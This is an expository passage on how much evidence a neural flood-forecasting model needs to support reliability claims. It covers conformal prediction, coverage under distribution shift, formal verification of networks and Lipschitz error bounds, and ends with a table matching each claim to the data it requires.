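1. Choose a score that is high when the outcome does not fit the forecast. For an upper limit on the river, take the observed level minus the model's median.
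2. Compute the score for all $n$ calibration days.
3. Let $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest score. If $k$ is larger than $n$, set $\hat q=\infty$.
4. For a new day, accept every level whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 999 calibration days and $\alpha=0.01$, $k$ is 990. If the 990th smallest score is 2.1 m, the upper limit for each new day is the model's median plus 2.1 m.

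The guarantee assumes that the $n+1$ days, including the new one, are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The new day's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores. If its rank is at most $k$, it is no larger than $\hat q$. (In case of ties, assign ranks at random.) Hence

$$\Pr(\text{score}\le\hat q)\ge\frac{k}{n+1}\ge1-\alpha.$$

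The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A network that predicts 2 m every day would also get valid limits, but they would be higher and so less useful.

This probability averages over possible calibration records. An unlucky record can give a limit that is too low, and the limit stays too low for as long as the office uses it. With 99 calibration days and a 90% target, about 6% of records give a limit that covers less than 85% of future days. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the target coverage to hold with 95% confidence for the record actually used. This takes at least 299 calibration days for 99% coverage and 2,995 for 99.9%. Failure counting gives the same numbers, because at these minimums the limit is the highest score on record and the condition is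 again $(1-p)^n\le0.05$. A cruder proof based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 15,178 days for 99% coverage.

Long and colleagues also study adding a fixed safety margin to the observed quantile. This gives a finite limit for any number of days, but choosing a margin that carries a guarantee requires knowing a minimum density for the scores. That minimum is usually unknown, so practitioners tune the margin on data and lose the guarantee.

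Coverage is also an average over inputs, so a 99% limit could hold on every ordinary day and fail on each of the 1% of days before a flood. Long and colleagues note that no method can generally guarantee exact coverage for each input without assumptions about the distribution. If an input is missing from the calibration data, its outputs could follow almost any distribution, so only an uninformative limit would be safe there. Calibrating separately for groups of days chosen in advance partly solves this, but a limit with 99% coverage on wet days then requires calibration data from 299 wet days.

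### Conformal limits when conditions shift

If the distribution of scores changes after calibration, coverage can fall. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound the loss of coverage by $\sqrt{2LW}$, where $W$ is the $W_1$ distance between the old and new score distributions and $L$ is the maximum density of the old distribution. This bound uses the same square-root conversion as before and is just as loose. With $L=0.5$ per metre and a shift of 0.02 m, the coverage of a 90% limit could drop to 76%.

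Xu and colleagues split the shift into a part from changed inputs and a part from a changed relation between inputs and outputs. They reduce the first by giving more weight to calibration examples whose inputs have become more common, and the second by training on data from several sources. On six datasets this cut the coverage gap to 3.2%, with prediction ranges 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. The test data were mixtures of the sources used in training, so the results offer little reassurance about conditions outside those sources, such as a newly dredged riverbed.

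The correction is simpler if we assume more, namely that the new scores are within a $W_\infty$ distance $\eta$ of the old ones, so that no score has to move further than $\eta$. Long and colleagues prove that adding $\eta$ to the limit then restores the guarantee. For a gauge that may have drifted by up to 5 cm, the limit rises by 5 cm.

Aolaritei and colleagues also allow a fraction $\rho$ of the scores to change by any amount. The corrected limit is then the quantile at the target coverage plus $\rho$, with $\eta$ added to the result. For 90% coverage with $\rho=2\%$ and $\eta=5$ cm, it is the 92% quantile plus 5 cm, apart from a small sample-size correction. With the same $\rho$ and a 99% target, no finite limit is safe. Somebody has to choose $\eta$ and $\rho$, and the old data give no basis for choosing them, as with the radius in robust training.

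*Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) addresses coverage at individual inputs under distribution shift. It bounds the coverage gap, averaged over inputs, using the Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outputs. Such a bound needs some limit on how fast the distribution of outputs changes with the input, because of cases like the sluice-gate example with 100 strips.

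### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a statement about a network's outputs for every input in a region, including untested inputs. For the river generator, which turns measurements $x$ and a random number $z$ into a level, one could try to prove that the level is above 4 m whenever all five measurements are at least 0.9 and $z$ is at least 0.8. Since $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1, a successful proof would show that the model forecasts at least a 20% chance of the river topping the wall for all such measurements.

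Exact methods for ReLU networks rely on each unit being either off or passing its input on unchanged. Once we fix which units are off, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can find its lowest output. Two hidden layers of 220 units each have $2^{440}$ on-off patterns, about $10^{132}$, though most never occur. Verification tools first compute rough limits, much as interval arithmetic does, and split the region into smaller parts only where those limits are too wide. The worst case remains exponential because the general problem is NP-complete.

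How hard it is to prove a property of a network depends as much on the size of the input region as on the size of the network. In an early success in 2017, researchers proved safety properties over large regions of inputs for the networks of ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and, like the river model, five inputs, yet some of the proofs took many hours. By 2022, the annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with over 100 million weights, but only for very small changes to particular pictures.

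A network can provably satisfy a property that is itself wrong. The proof that the model forecasts a high flood risk in wet conditions does not show that the forecast is right, because we have no formula for the river's behavior to check it against. The proof also covers only the stated region, and rounding errors can invalidate it, as they can interval certificates.

Verifying each output can be easier than verifying the network. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, notes that a proof assistant such as Lean can certify a mathematical proof however it was produced, so an unreliable network can still give a fully reliable proof. He adds that scientific computing has no such universal check. A flood forecast can't be checked this way either, because its correctness depends on what the river does.

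### Bounds from the trained network's Lipschitz constant

Makridakis derives error bounds from the computed network instead of from the whole family of networks. Let $g$ be an exact target, such as the mean level from a simulator, and let $e(x)=|\hat f(x)-g(x)|$ be the trained network's error. If $\hat f-g$ has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, then the simplest version of his bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu e\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e(x_i)+\Lambda\,W_1(\mu,\mu_N),$$

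where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs in use and $\mu_N$ is that of the $N$ training inputs. This is the bound for shifted inputs, with the training inputs as the old distribution. The network may depend on the training data in any way, and there is no need to limit the other networks that training could have returned.

The bound is loose with five input variables. If the simulator's constant is 1 and the network's is 1.5, $\Lambda$ is at most 2.5. For 11,000 training points, $W_1(\mu,\mu_N)$ is of order 0.16, so even a network that fits the training data perfectly has a bound of about 0.4 m. Makridakis expects that a better analysis could make the second term shrink like $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, but this is an open problem.

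He avoids it by using new inputs. The error at each new input is a single number, so comparing a sample of errors with their true distribution is a one-dimensional problem however many input variables the network has. With 10,000 new simulator runs and errors between 0 and 1 m, the extra term is at most 0.005 m on average. For the average error, an ordinary confidence interval for a mean works just as well and doesn't need a Lipschitz constant.

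The Lipschitz constant is more useful for the worst case. We can divide the cube into $20^5$ cells and compare the network with the simulator at the centre of each. No input is more than 0.025 from a centre, so the error anywhere is at most the largest error found plus $2.5\times0.025\approx0.06$ m. This takes 3.2 million simulator runs, which is feasible if the simulator is fast. With a hundred inputs, the same grid would need $20^{100}$ runs, which is infeasible.

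A reliability claim that relies on the network's Lipschitz constant needs an upper bound on that constant. Measuring slopes between sample points gives only a lower bound, because the network may be steeper somewhere between them. A verification tool can sometimes find a tighter upper bound than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

The bounds also require exact target values. With real river levels, the scatter would keep the bound at 0.80 m or more even if the network predicted the median perfectly.

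Differential equations are a favourable exception, because one can check how closely the network's solution satisfies the equation without knowing the true solution. Makridakis gives error bounds based on this check for equations such as those for steady groundwater flow. A simple example is $-u''=f$ on $[0,1]$ with $u=0$ at both ends. If the network's solution $v$ is also zero at both ends, and $-v''$ differs from $f$ by at most $r$ everywhere, then $v$ differs from $u$ by at most $r/8$.

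### What the flood office can claim

Each sentence in a reliability claim for the river model needs its own evidence. The amounts of data below assume that days are independent and conditions do not change.

| Sentence in the claim | Check | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The level stays below the model's upper limit on at least 99% of days." | Conformal prediction | At least 299 calibration days, for 95% confidence |
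| "Floods without a warning happen on at most one day in 3,600." | Failure count | 11,000 days without such a flood |
| "When the model says 10%, the water tops the wall about 10% of the time." | Calibration test | 400 days with that forecast, for a margin of 3 points |
| "The model forecasts better than our present method." | CRPS | Both forecasts for the same days, often thousands of them |
| "The model gives at least a 20% flood risk whenever all five measurements are 0.9 or higher." | Formal verification | The network's weights, and no river data |
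| "The model's mean level is within 0.1 m of the simulator's on average." | Error on new simulator runs | About 10,000 runs with exact values |

None of these checks supports the claim that the network's distribution is within 0.05 m of the river's for every set of measurements, which is how the theorem might be read. No two days have exactly the same measurements, so the office sees only one draw from the river's distribution for each set and can only compare averages over many days.

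If engineers dredge the riverbed, the verified property and the agreement with the old simulator still hold, but the evidence from past river levels no longer applies. The office could have a new 99% upper limit after 299 independent days. To repeat the claim about one day in 3,600, it would need another 30 years without an unwarned flood.
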